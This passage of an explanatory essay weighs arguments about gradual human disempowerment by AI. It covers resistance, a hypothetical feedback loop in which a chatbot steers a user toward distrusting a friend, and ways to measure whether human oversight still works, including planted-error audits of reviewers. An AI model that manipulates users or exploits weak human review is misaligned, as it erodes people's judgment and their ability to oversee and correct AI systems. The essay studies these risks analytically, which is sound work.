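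Collecting more weak evidence doesn't solve the problem. Ten independent observations from the middle column would raise the 10% to about 27%, but if all ten happened because companies like cheap software, they are closer to one observation than to ten. Someone who searched until they found ten fitting cases would probably have found them in either kind of world, so the list should hardly change anyone's mind.

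El Louadi's appeal to absent evidence leaves out how likely clear signs of disempowerment would be by now if the thesis were true. The same method shows why this matters. Suppose the thesis starts with a 10% probability, and clear signs never appear if it is false. If a true thesis had only a 10% chance of producing clear signs by now, their absence lowers the thesis's probability to about 9%. If that chance was 80%, the probability falls to about 2%. People who disagree about how reassuring the absence of signs is may therefore be disagreeing about how early the signs would appear.

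### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out most of what would slow the process, such as strikes, revolts and differences between countries. The European Union's labour protections might soften the loss of jobs, for instance, while the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI for its own reasons. In the example of spreading damage, resistance could reduce the percentage of damage passed on in each round.

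Jedlička thinks that even the expectation of powerful AI might change AI's course. If enough people believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A forecast of disempowerment could instead frighten voters and workers into preventing it. He calls this reaction a "social singularity" if it becomes strong enough to redirect AI.

He also expects people to push back when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom. There is some recent evidence of this, though not quite of the kind he had in mind. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied protests by ChatGPT users who wanted to keep the model GPT-4o. Users who wrote about losing a choice were more likely to frame their complaints as a matter of rights. People may therefore fight hard both for control over AI and to keep depending on it.

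Kulveit and colleagues offer the best reply. They discuss resistance but expect it to weaken. Strikes hurt because work stops. Governments hesitate to attack their own people partly because soldiers and police come from the same population and might refuse. If AI can do the work and much of the policing, protesters lose both advantages. States funded mainly by oil already depend less on their taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

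State support for people who have lost their wages might not solve this, because it would give the government more power over them just as they lost power over it.

*Why Some Strikes Last Longer* (2026) supports part of this reply, although it isn't about AI. It models a strike at an institution where some people keep working. Their work discourages others from striking, but it also reduces the disruption, so the institution has less reason to settle and the strike can last longer. By the same logic, workers whom AI had mostly replaced could strike for months and gain very little.

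Historical cases don't settle the dispute. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but their revolt had little lasting effect even though the economy still depended on human labour. By contrast, Dutch parents and American tenants, whom nobody particularly needed, won changes through parliament and the courts. But those institutions operate in societies that still depend on people's work and taxes, and nobody has seen whether they would protect people as well if that changed.

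Much therefore depends on whether people resist while they still have leverage. Swoboda and colleagues similarly think that, of the many opportunities humanity might have to stop a dangerous superintelligence, those before anyone builds it are much more promising than those afterwards. Gradual disempowerment may have no deadline as obvious as the building of a superintelligence.

Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can leave the people in power stronger, that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that having escaped earlier technological traps doesn't guarantee another escape. His argument is a good reason to doubt that society will slide smoothly into disempowerment, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome.

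### Social media as a source of hypotheses

Today's cases can also help researchers decide what to test. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use social media this way in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They say that social media's history can't prove that AI will have the same effects.

A feed can do harm even if every post in it is acceptable. One study found that users who received approval for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. A chatbot might create a similar loop. If someone repeatedly asks whether an argument with a friend proves that the friend can't be trusted, each answer may be kind and plausible, but after 20 conversations the user may find it hard to consider any other explanation.

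Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots could tighten this loop because they write a new answer for each user, learn why the user reacts a certain way, may remember earlier conversations, and give advice on many parts of life. These are hypotheses, and researchers can test some of them directly, for example by giving similar users the same chatbot with and without memory.

Today's cases also show how easily research on disempowerment can mislead. In a four-week experiment with chatbots, the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but loneliness or other problems may have led them to use it more. Li and colleagues therefore want studies that follow the same people for longer and, where possible, randomly vary one feature at a time.

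"Trajectory neglect" is the term for safety tests that look only at single answers or dramatic events and miss harms that build up over time. The warning is sensible, but the difficulty of seeing a harm is not evidence that it exists. Experiments on social media feeds mostly found small effects, so the comparison with social media could turn out to be reassuring. Even a proven effect on users' beliefs would not by itself show that people were losing influence over companies or governments.

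### Measures that could tell the difference

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. These figures would measure how much people have delegated to AI, but they could be high even if people were getting what they wanted.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing human reviewers by planting examples they should reject. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and five are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches four of the five approves 96, and a reviewer who never reads the recommendations approves all 100. Their approval rates are almost the same. If an auditor plants 100 bad recommendations among the real ones, the careful reviewer should catch about 80 of them and the other reviewer none.

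Such a test could have helped show whether Uber's staff in Kraków really reviewed drivers' cases. But a commenter on the proposal points out that planted errors tend to be the kind testers expect. Reviewers may also spot a mistake and do nothing because they fear legal liability, or because their employer is slow to act. The auditor should therefore also check whether the decision changes, using invented cases so that nobody loses a job because of the test.

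Another approach measures how much a person's choices affect what happens. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a definition of empowerment from information theory, based on how much someone's actions reveal about the result. Suppose a courier chooses between two work areas, picking each half the time. If the app always respects the choice, the courier has one bit of influence. If it sends the courier to the other area a quarter of the time, that influence falls to about 0.19 bits. If it assigns areas by coin toss, the courier has no influence. The courier can still end up in either area in every case, so a list of possible outcomes would not show the loss.

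The number is an incomplete measure. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of someone who has a remote control for the universe but no idea what the buttons do. That person's actions would have enormous effects, but they would hardly be powerful. A good test should therefore also cover whether people can predict what a system will do.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares what people could achieve alone with what they can expect to achieve with an AI adviser, measured against their original goals. If someone could reach 60 points alone, reaching 70 with the adviser means the advice helped, and reaching 50 means it disempowered them by 10 points. Using the original goals prevents an adviser from seeming helpful because it persuaded people to want less.

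These tests mostly concern individuals. For whole institutions, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* recommends measuring separately how often people detect a specified problem in time and how often they then stop it. If a regulator detects 80% of serious failures in time and stops half of those, it stops 40% overall. Changes in this percentage over time would be more informative than a single measurement, because in Christiano's pattern the percentage would fall as AI spread.

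The most direct test would be to compare places where AI replaces workers early with similar places where it does so later. Researchers could check whether governments that come to rely less on taxes on wages also become slower to fix public services, answer complaints or change unpopular policies. They would need to start collecting data before the jobs disappear, because otherwise they would have no baseline.
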